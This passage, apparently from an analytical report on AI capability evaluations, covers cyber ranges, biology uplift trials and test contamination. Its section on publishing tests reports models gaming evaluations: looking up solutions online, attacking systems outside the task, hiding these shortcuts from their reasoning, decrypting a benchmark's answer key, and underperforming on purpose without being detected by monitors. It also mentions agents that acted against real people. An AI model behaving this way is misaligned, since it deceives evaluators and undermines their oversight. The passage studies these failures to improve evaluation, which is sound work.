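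Partial credit would normally help here, as it did on The Last Ones, where counting completed steps distinguished between models that never finished. It is harder to award on a range without a planted route, because the designers can't list the steps in advance. They could still give credit for milestones that any attack would have to pass, but there may be few of these if models can take different routes.

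The results on this range also don't show which of the two Astra models is the better attacker. Both succeeded in every run, but there were so few runs that the true success rates could be as low as about 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much, but time depends on how fast OpenAI's servers produce text, and cost depends on its prices. Tokens per solved run would be a better measure of efficiency. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 73.1 million. A fair ranking would compare that with GPT-6 Astra's figure on the same network, then repeat the comparison on other networks.

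The result can't be added to the earlier curve either. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, and the three models it reported on Zero Energy do not appear in its published results for The Last Ones.

### What the test conditions left out

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, starting on 10 November, before OpenAI released the model.

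The network was also less secure than the word "hardened" might suggest. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off several Windows protections because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets from a machine's memory. Turning them off may have opened some attack routes that a well-run company would have closed. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was somewhat less than fully hardened.

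Some omissions may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems found in large organisations, so there were fewer places to break in, though also less to search. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. This is a reasonable reading of what the models could do to that network, but it applies less to a defended one, where alerts might have stopped the same attack early.

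### A misconfigured router

Correcting one fault in the range will change the test. AISI intended the model to start outside the company and compromise its outward-facing machines before reaching anything inside. But a mistake in the range's router let the model fake connections that appeared to come from within the network and use them to reach protected internal services directly, including the servers that control accounts and permissions. AISI concluded that the models had in effect started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold inside the network.

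AISI wanted to measure two things in sequence, breaking in from outside and then moving around inside, and the misconfigured router let models skip the first. Their successes are therefore good evidence about moving around inside but weak evidence about breaking in. This is the better argument for calling the misconfiguration a fault, though it isn't obvious that it should count as one. Real companies misconfigure routers, and in a range with no planted route, every way in is something the designers overlooked, so a model that notices an unintended opening has arguably done what it was being tested on.

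The comparison among the three OpenAI models is still valid if they all faced the same router. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure looks slightly worse, since an easier route was available. But if AISI repairs the router and a new model then solves the range in 8 of 12 runs, that would look like a decline from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12, even though the task would be harder and the new model may be much stronger.

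So a repair breaks the series, and AISI would have to rerun some models to make the old and new scores comparable. It could probably skip GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the original range. Closing a route should make the range harder or leave its difficulty unchanged, so Sol is unlikely to solve the repaired version on the same budget unless it wasted its tokens on the faulty route. Both Astra models need new runs because their scores could fall. At the median costs above, twelve runs of each would come to roughly $7,200. Access may be a larger obstacle than cost, since AISI would need the same pre-release checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which only OpenAI can supply.

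AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold inside it. This is better than a simple repair because the foothold test should closely resemble the test the models actually took. Those two tests aren't identical, since faking connections from an outside machine differs from controlling a machine inside. If GPT-6.2 Astra again solved nearly every run from the foothold, AISI could reasonably treat the old results as part of the foothold series. It would still need to start a new series for attacks from outside.

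AISI could also keep running the faulty build under its own version name. This would take few resources and give every later model a score comparable with the first three. But both Astra models have already reached the build's ceiling, so it would mainly be useful for testing weaker models.

### What to freeze before a rerun

The router shows how small a change can matter. For a valid rerun, the evaluator has to hold at least these things constant:

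| What to freeze | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Machine images, with router and firewall rules | One altered setting opens or closes a route |
| Patch level | An update removes a flaw that earlier models used |
| The attacker's tools | A newer version includes a ready-made exploit |
| Internet access | One model looks up what another had to work out |
| Objective and starting information | A hint or a password removes part of the work |
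| Scorer | Different events count as progress, or different runs as valid |
| Budget of tokens and time | One model continues where another had to stop |

Freezing the machines takes more work for a range than for a CTF, which usually consists of a few containers (lightweight packages of software that start in the same state each time). Ghanem described how AISI builds its ranges by running many virtual machines inside a controlling program on powerful physical servers. This lets AISI include different operating systems, firewalls and deliberately unpatched software, all of which the evaluator has to save together. The evaluator also needs to freeze the controlling program, because it was the reason AISI turned off Credential Guard. If a later version allowed AISI to turn that protection back on, the network would become more realistic and the old scores would no longer apply.

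Exact copies of the range matter even within a single test. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs total more hours than the four days of testing, so AISI must have run several copies at once. Saved images also age slightly as the certificates and trial licences inside them expire. Before any rerun, it is sensible to confirm that a known attack still works from start to finish.

Updating the software on the simulated network changes the test, but leaving it unpatched also makes results harder to compare over time. Flaws in the old software gradually become public, so a model trained a year later may already have learned about weaknesses that GPT-6.2 Astra had to discover. Cutting off internet access during the run doesn't remove that knowledge. The frozen network therefore becomes easier for newer models even if they are no better at finding flaws. The evaluator can keep the old build for comparison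 and add a freshly patched one, but must then run every new model twice.

Scoring is simpler on Zero Energy, where a program can check a recovered password hash as easily as a CTF's hidden string, than on The Last Ones, where counting steps requires rules about what completes each one. Both ranges need a rule for when to discard runs. Excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run was reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model, and counting it as a failure would only lower the result to 11 of 12. But longer runs are more likely to be interrupted, and runs that are going badly tend to be long, so discarding every interrupted run will tend to make slow models look better than they are.

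A token budget that was large enough for one range may be too small for the next. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy used more than 73 million tokens, and some might not have finished under the 100-million-token limit that AISI set for The Last Ones. This is another reason to publish scores as a curve against token budget.

Sometimes an evaluator has good reason to change a condition. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI ran cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled until July 2026, when agents in one evaluation acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed. Models had no internet access on Zero Energy, but if an earlier result on another range depended on it, AISI would need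 to rerun the older model offline before comparing it with a newer one.

### How long each range stayed informative

The simple chain model gives a rough idea of how long a range should stay useful for comparing models. If a model fails each of *n* steps with a small probability *q*, its chance of finishing is about e^(−*nq*), which is 10% when *nq* is 2.3 and 90% when *nq* is 0.105. Moving from 10% to 90%, the informative part of the scale, requires cutting the failure rate per step about 22-fold, or four and a half halvings, regardless of the number of steps. A longer range therefore delays when models begin to finish it but doesn't lengthen the period in which the finishing rate separates them.

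That period lasts about 21 months if failure rates halve every 4.7 months, the pace at which time horizons were doubling in AISI's February estimate. But a model with three independent tries at each step needs to cut its failure rate per try only 2.8-fold, which would take about seven months.

Models progressed through the actual ranges faster than the longer estimate predicted. No model finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but by late spring one checkpoint was finishing it in six out of ten runs. Its step counts had been informative since GPT-4o, and they remain useful for models behind the frontier, such as the open-weight GLM-5.2. Cooling Tower went from unsolved to three successes in ten runs that same spring, so most of its scale was still available for measuring stronger models.

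Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but the first time AISI used it, the rate at which models finished it did not separate OpenAI's two strongest models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range may still separate other models and remain a demanding test for developers a few months behind OpenAI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither model completed the institute's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy.

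## Repeating trials with human participants

An evaluator can save a simulated network and run the same attack again with a new model. In biology, a person has to do much of the work, so the evaluator also has to find out how much the model helps that person. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without a model on a task that stands in for a harmful project, and the difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. The control group normally has internet access. Anthropic says it allows this in its trials because AI's usefulness should be compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative.

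Trials with human participants are the hardest end-to-end design to repeat. Someone who has spent weeks on the task is no longer a novice, so every trial needs new recruits, who may be more able or better motivated than the last group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for such tests, warns that incentives can greatly affect participants' performance and that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. Graders and marking schemes can also change between trials.

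### A laboratory trial of novices

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Seventy-seven could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet.

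The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, so the trial found no significant uplift. But it could easily have missed a real one, because success was much rarer than the researchers had planned for (about 40% with AI and 19% without it). At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

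Counting partial progress was more informative, as it was on the cyber ranges. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and 69% of its participants completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of the control group (*p* = 0.059). A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

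The trial was not fully end-to-end. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, and the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus production task, so participants could attempt it even if they had failed to assemble DNA in the previous task.

Anyone repeating this trial would face awkward choices, even with the same staff and laboratory. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the standard for moving past the first task because so few people were meeting it. They also gave the AI group new models as they came out, adding GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore reflects a changing set of models, and it can't be used to rank the three developers because participants could switch freely between models.

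The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The AI group had done most of its work with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) dates from the same month. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. The trial doesn't show how much these later models would help a novice.

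Suppose Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, and 21 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 in the control group, the same control result as before. The new trial would show clear uplift, with a success rate about 4 times as high in the AI group as in the control group. The evidence that uplift had grown since 2025 would be much weaker (*p* of about 0.04), because the first trial's estimate of that ratio is so imprecise. A direct comparison of the two AI groups, 4 of 77 with 21 of 77, gives a *p*-value below 0.001, but it assumes that the recruits, the laboratory and the grading were equally favourable both times. The control groups are there to check that assumption.

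### Anthropic's successive trials

Anthropic has published a longer series of these trials in the system cards that report its tests of each new model. Few other developers have published anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found a human uplift trial from only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

In the first trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside recruits averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while the company's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it.

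A few months later, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with groups of eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53. The models' system card also revised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from 2.1 to 1.53 under an updated marking scheme. It is unclear whether Deloitte had regraded the original plans. The revision changes the ranking, because Sonnet 4's uplift is lower than its predecessor's original figure but higher than the revised one.

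Small groups also make each ratio uncertain. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If the ± values are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. That extends well past 2.8, the highest uplift that Anthropic had judged would keep risk acceptable. The comparison between the two new models is more reliable, because the 21-point gap between them is more than three times its standard error and both groups took part in the same round of testing.

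In another Anthropic trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the procedure, out of a possible 18. The results below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, except those for the last two models, which come from its card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each control score was calculated by dividing the assisted score by the published ratio.

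| Model | Days allowed | Control score | Assisted score | Ratio | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 31% | 40% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 27% | 50% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 34% | 67% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | – | – | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | – | – | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.5 scored 17 points higher than people using Opus 4, but the ratio of assisted to control scores barely rose because the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial also scored higher. Anthropic attributed the better control score to the longer deadline and compared each assisted group with the control group from its own trial. That was the right choice, but it kept the ratio from passing 2, which Anthropic had said beforehand would be an important signal. The ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5's own control group and would have been 2.44 with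 Opus 4's.

The critical failures are just as hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 looks worse than the older Opus 4.5, but its users had 16 working hours over three days, while Opus 4.5's users had the same hours over four. The Mythos Preview card also gives Opus 4.5's average as 5.6 failures, but the earlier card gave 5.8.

Anthropic also changed the warning level. For Opus 4.5, an average below 4.5 critical failures would have counted as an important signal. For Mythos Preview, the level was 1.8, so its average of 4.3 did not count as one, though it would have under the old level. Anthropic had said the old thresholds were highly conservative and might change.

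The design changed again for Claude Mythos 5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. This time it gave a similar assignment to five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. Such teams may well represent a serious attacker better than lone biologists do, but a better result could be due to the model or to the added teammates.

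The same exercise can give different results when repeated. To test Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with AI experts to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so one strong team could change the result, and the difference doesn't show that the newer model was less able to make up for missing expertise.

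### When the control group improves

A ratio of scores depends as much on the control group as on the assisted one. Suppose people using a certain model always score 60%:

| Control score | Uplift ratio | Difference | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 | 40 points | 5.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 30 points | 3.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.5 |

People using the model produce equally good work in every row, but its uplift halves as the control group improves. A better model can even appear worse than its predecessor. If a new model raises the assisted score to 72% while the control score rises from 20% to 40%, the ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.8.

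The last column shows that a fixed threshold can become impossible to reach. In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic associated an uplift of at least 5 with significant additional risk. But with a control score of 25%, the ratio of average scores can't exceed 4, even if every assisted plan is perfect. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This may refer to the assisted group's own score, since the previous card used an 80% average as a warning level.

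The same problem would affect a repeat of the Active Site trial. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. With the 2025 control group, fivefold uplift means that about a third of assisted novices succeed. If 20% of a future control group succeeded, fivefold uplift would mean that all assisted novices succeeded.

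Control groups are likely to improve because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and because people who use chatbots every day may bring what they have learned into the trial. Active Site blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the participants' devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

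Researchers who repeat a trial can keep the same baseline or update it. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said it measured success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline like this suits a series meant to track the total effect of AI, though it becomes harder to recreate each year. A control group with today's ordinary tools shows what a new model adds to what people already have, which is more relevant to deciding whether to release that model. If uplift falls against an updated baseline, it may only be because the control group already benefits from earlier AI.

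### Biology tests that can be rerun in hours

Component batteries avoid most of these problems because they don't need participants. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions, many with images, about practical virology. Expert virologists average 22%. Anthropic's system cards give these scores, with a second column for a version that it updated in 2026 to support newer models' reasoning settings:

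| Model | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

The VCT still distinguishes Mythos Preview from the Opus 4 models, but it doesn't clearly separate the newest ones. Opus 5 scores three points higher than Mythos 5 on the original version and four points lower on the updated one. Anthropic considers the differences between the versions unimportant for its risk assessment. That is reasonable because all these models far outscore the experts, but the differences do matter for anyone using the test to rank models.

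Models have less room to improve on other question sets. On parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge, Opus 4.5 scored 91% on finding errors in protocols, 85% on working with DNA sequences, 76% on planning DNA assembly and 69% on interpreting figures. It beat the human baseline on all but the last. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and the card did not include LAB-Bench. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly and named the VCT as an exception.

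Scores on Anthropic's automated tests of longer virology projects have also stopped changing much. On one test, five models from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 scored between 77% and 82%. Mythos 5 scored lowest, which Anthropic traced to shorter answers that left out details that earned credit.

A newer test appears to separate models better. Dyno Therapeutics supplies unpublished measurements of RNA sequences, and the model has to predict how well other sequences will work and design better ones. On this test, Mythos Preview did moderately better than Opus 4.6 and much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic later added measures that distinguish recent models more clearly, such as how well a model predicts the best-performing 5% of sequences.

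The larger drawback of these tests is that better scores may not mean more help for a novice in a laboratory. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but Active Site's participants, who could use o3, were no more likely to complete the core tasks. By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Models working alone often did better than the novices with AI.

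That last finding suggests that a model can improve faster than its users learn to benefit from it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though an image can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. A battery would show the model's improvement at once, but a human trial might miss it. A later trial might also show a gain when the model had not changed, because people had become better at using it.

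### Making trials comparable

The best remedy is to test old and new models in the same trial and randomly assign participants between them, so that recruits, deadlines, graders and internet tools affect every group alike. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, with twelve people using the new model, ten using Opus 4.6 and six using only the internet. The drop from 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence of progress than any comparison with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested earlier.

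This design also needs only about a quarter as many participants, if results vary by the same amount within every group. A direct comparison involves two groups, while comparing the uplifts from two separate trials involves four, each with its own chance variation. To reach the same precision, the separate trials need twice as many groups, each twice as large.

To extend the comparison over several years, researchers could include the same reference model in every trial. If people using that model did better in 2027 than in 2026, the improvement would have to come from the participants or the conditions. An open-weight model would work well because researchers can keep its files, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic's trials for Mythos 5 don't appear to have included an older model, so they can't continue the comparison Anthropic began with Opus 4.6.

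METR (2026), in a post by one of the Active Site trial's authors, reported that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Most of that cost was fixed, and adding another model was straightforward once participants had been recruited. But each new group needs its own participants. Splitting Active Site's 153 recruits three ways would have left about 51 in each group, in a trial that already had too few successes.

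Blind regrading removes the effect of changes in marking. Researchers keep every written plan, remove names and dates, mix old plans with new ones, and have the same graders score them all under the current scheme. This could have shown how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall from 2.1 to 1.53 came from the change in marking scheme. It can't correct for a longer deadline or a stronger group of recruits.

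Laboratory samples don't keep in the same way, but instruments can score much of the work. Active Site measured cell counts and DNA sequences, and its assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. It also kept chat logs and search histories, which would let researchers check whether later participants used AI differently. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure. If two trials used the same checkpoints, researchers could see where later participants got further, even if few finished.

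For written tasks, a model can also do the trial task alone. Anthropic had Mythos Preview produce five protocols on its own, and they averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using it. Anthropic could give the same task to older and newer models without recruiting anyone. But these runs measure the model's own ability and don't show whether a person could make use of it.

The METR post suggests running batteries on every new model and large human trials about twice a year to check what the battery scores mean in practice. When decisions require constant evidence, it suggests a trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. It also argues that benchmarks are closer in cost to trials than they look, because models soon outperform experts and the benchmark can then no longer rule out danger. That is a fair point about safety decisions, but a battery can still track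 progress after models outperform experts, as the VCT did.

Twice-yearly trials would still come after many releases. In its post, METR accepts this for closed models, whose developers can strengthen safeguards after release, but not for models that developers can't withdraw. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its evaluations with human participants. A few large trials with a reference model would probably track change better than a small trial for every release.

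## How publishing a test weakens it

Evaluators publish tests so that other people can check the tasks and run them on other models. But once a task is public, its solution usually becomes public too, and a model's score can then change without any change in its skill. This can happen in four ways: solutions enter the training data, an agent finds solutions online during a run, a model recognises the test and behaves differently, or developers train on similar tasks and scores on the test rise faster than the general skill behind them.

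### Solutions in the training data

A model may recall a solution from its training data instead of working it out, and a newer model's training data is usually more likely to include one.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for this effect by entering AI agents in five live CTF competitions in 2025. The challenges had no published solutions yet. The agents' success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder challenges in the live competitions.

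Lee and colleagues also ran a comparison that held difficulty constant. Two models each attempted the same 180 NYU challenges twice, the second time with an instruction to set aside anything they knew from training and rely on their own reasoning. Together they succeeded in 49 of 360 attempts without the instruction and 35 of 360 with it. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to contamination, but the evidence is only suggestive. The instruction may have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge as well as remembered solutions. And if the results are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

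A more reliable sign is a drop in scores at a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If a model does better on tasks published before its cutoff than on similar tasks published afterwards, and a model with a different cutoff shows the drop at a different date, exposure is the likely cause. A change in the tasks' difficulty would affect both models at the same date.

### Solutions found during a run

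An agent with internet access can look up an answer it did not learn in training. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST searched its own test logs for such cases. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked them. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a public set of CTFs, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution and one in which the older o3 did. It found none for any other model.

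Each task wrongly counted as solved adds 2.5 points on a 40-task test, so even four cases can matter. Lookups could have added up to 7.5 points to GPT-5's score. The bias also favours newer models, because searching for a solution takes skill too. CAISI notes that lookup can occur even when a task is newer than the model, so using recently published tasks does not prevent it.

Lookups had a much larger effect when Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool. Its success rate on the NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or 62 more successes across three models and 180 challenges. The logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying an answer from an outside source, so copying could explain the whole gain, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway.

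AISI monitors its cyber tests for a wider set of banned shortcuts, including online lookup and attacks on systems outside the task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined attempted some of them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives attempt rates over 475 runs per model, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That gap is too large to be chance, so an evaluator who failed to catch successful shortcuts could favour one developer's models over another's. However, AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts inflated its published results.

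To detect lookups, reviewers have to examine what the model did, because asking it is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

### Models that recognise the test

Publishing a test can affect scores even when no solution leaks. Descriptions and transcripts of the test may enter a later model's training data and help that model recognise the test. The model might then hold back, which would make it look less dangerous than it is, or it might try harder.

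A model that recognizes a test may also look up the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a short incident notice, reports that Anthropic's model identified BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking it and decrypted the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. The model did so when testers pushed it to, so this doesn't show that its published cyber scores are too low. But it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety.

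Evaluators can check whether a model recognizes a published task by changing the task's names, story and file layout but keeping the same underlying problem. A lower score on the published version suggests that the model is holding back, and a higher score suggests that it remembers the solution or tries harder. These effects can cancel out, so equal scores don't rule out either. Reading the model's reasoning may help, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

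### Training on similar tasks

Developers can raise a model's score without using the test itself, by training the model on many tasks in the same style. CTFs suit this well because computers can grade them. Armadin claims to have passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, which suggests that focused work can raise such scores quickly.

The model does get better at those tasks, but the improvement may not fully carry over to attacks that look different. To measure how much carries over, an evaluator can compare the gain on the published test with gains on tests of related skills in unfamiliar formats.

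GPT-6 Astra does well on this check. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on 19 privately developed programs, it rose from 55.9% to 88.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Practice on public tests is unlikely to explain gains of about 32 points on both benchmarks. Private material doesn't prevent saturation, however, since Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench tasks within four attempts.

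### 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a rebuilt version

OpenAI's results for Astra on ExploitBench are the most striking recent case of possible contamination. The test contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working exploit. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose.

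Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned in the system card that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different published one and used that. This showed that Astra could attack that version of V8, but not that it could exploit the assigned flaw.

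OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that concern about contamination led the company to build a second version from recent vulnerabilities, all of which became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The two versions differ in other ways too:

| | ExploitBench | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 historical | 20 from June to August 2026 |
| Target | V8 | V8 and official Chrome releases |
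| Scoring | Partial credit, with full marks for code execution in any of five attempts | Probably the average rate of code execution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The 61-point fall in Astra's score may not be due to exposure alone, because the rebuilt version is probably also harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the original vulnerabilities were all known or strongly suspected to allow arbitrary code execution. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the new ones may not, so a perfect score may be impossible. ExploitGym, a similar test, didn't select its vulnerabilities this way, and its creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them were exploitable. If 65% of the rebuilt set were exploitable, Astra's 39% would be 60% of the achievable maximum.

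The scoring could account for even more of the fall. With 20 tasks, the share that a model solves at least once must be a multiple of 5%, so 39% is probably an average over repeated attempts. If OpenAI had given full marks for one success in five attempts, as on the original, Astra's score could have been anywhere from 39% to about 92%. It would be 39% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, and 92% if it had the same chance of solving every task.

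GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, by 73 points, or by 67 using the 11.5% that OpenAI reports for it with fewer limits on run length. The new tasks could be harder, or both models could have seen the old ones, and Sol's scores don't show which explanation is right. Comparing the sizes of the falls doesn't help either, because Astra had reached the original test's ceiling.

Separating exposure from difficulty takes two models with different knowledge cutoffs, two batches of tasks and identical scoring. One batch should become public between the two cutoffs, so that only the newer model could have seen it in training, and the other after both. Suppose the results were:

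| | Batch published between the cutoffs | Batch published after both |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 25% |
| Newer model | 60% | 40% |

The older model has seen neither batch, so its five-point drop reflects a difference in difficulty. The newer model leads by 30 points on the batch it may have seen and by 15 on the other. The extra 15 points are the estimated effect of exposure, assuming its advantage in skill is the same on both batches. OpenAI's 20 tasks would be too few to detect this effect reliably. If the gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier examples, each batch needs about 63 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect.

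Astra scored higher than Sol on both versions, so its lead doesn't depend on resolving this. During the rebuilt test, Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, which recalling a published solution can't explain.

Recall is not always a measurement error, because many computers run software without the latest patches, and a model that remembers old flaws can help someone attack them. The 100% result overstates Astra's ability to develop new exploits, but it may be useful evidence of the danger to unpatched systems.

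### What a leak does to each design

A single leak can do far more damage to an end-to-end scenario than to a battery. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a model passes the twelfth step 5% of the time and every other step 99% of the time. If a published walkthrough raises its pass rate on the twelfth step to 99%, the model will finish about 72% of attacks instead of about 4%. In a battery of 70 tasks, one leaked solution can raise the average score by at most 1.4 points.

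A battery also recovers more easily from a leak. If 20 of the 70 tasks leak, the evaluator can drop them and keep the other 50. Under the earlier assumptions, this raises the smallest statistically significant difference between two models only from 7 points to about 8.

The evaluator can also use the 50 fresh tasks to check whether the leak mattered. If a model trained before the leak is available, the evaluator can compare the newer model's lead over it on the leaked tasks with its lead on the fresh ones. This check is fairly insensitive, since the two leads have to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

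A scenario doesn't allow such a comparison, because a walkthrough usually covers the whole route and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The transcript may offer some evidence. A model that goes straight to the right machine without exploring may have known where to look, or it may just be good at guessing. An evaluator who has no prepared variants of the scenario probably has to retire it.

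On the other hand, evaluators can describe a scenario in much more detail than a component test without spoiling it. Epoch AI describes AISI's and OpenAI's cyber ranges well enough for a reader to understand what they test, but reveals nothing that would let a model complete them. This is harder with a CTF, because naming the type of flaw may give away most of the solution.

A more detailed outline gives away more of the test. Jiang and colleagues raised their best model's success rate by 40 points by giving it a detailed briefing, which would invalidate a comparison with any model that had not received the same help. The model still failed almost half the time, so a model can have much left to work out even when the attack has been described in detail.

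AISI's account of Zero Energy reveals that the router accepts fake internal connections, which helps an attacker much more than knowing that the company has three separate account systems. Future models may learn about this fault from AISI's report, so the faulty build is less useful as a fixed reference than it was before AISI described the fault.

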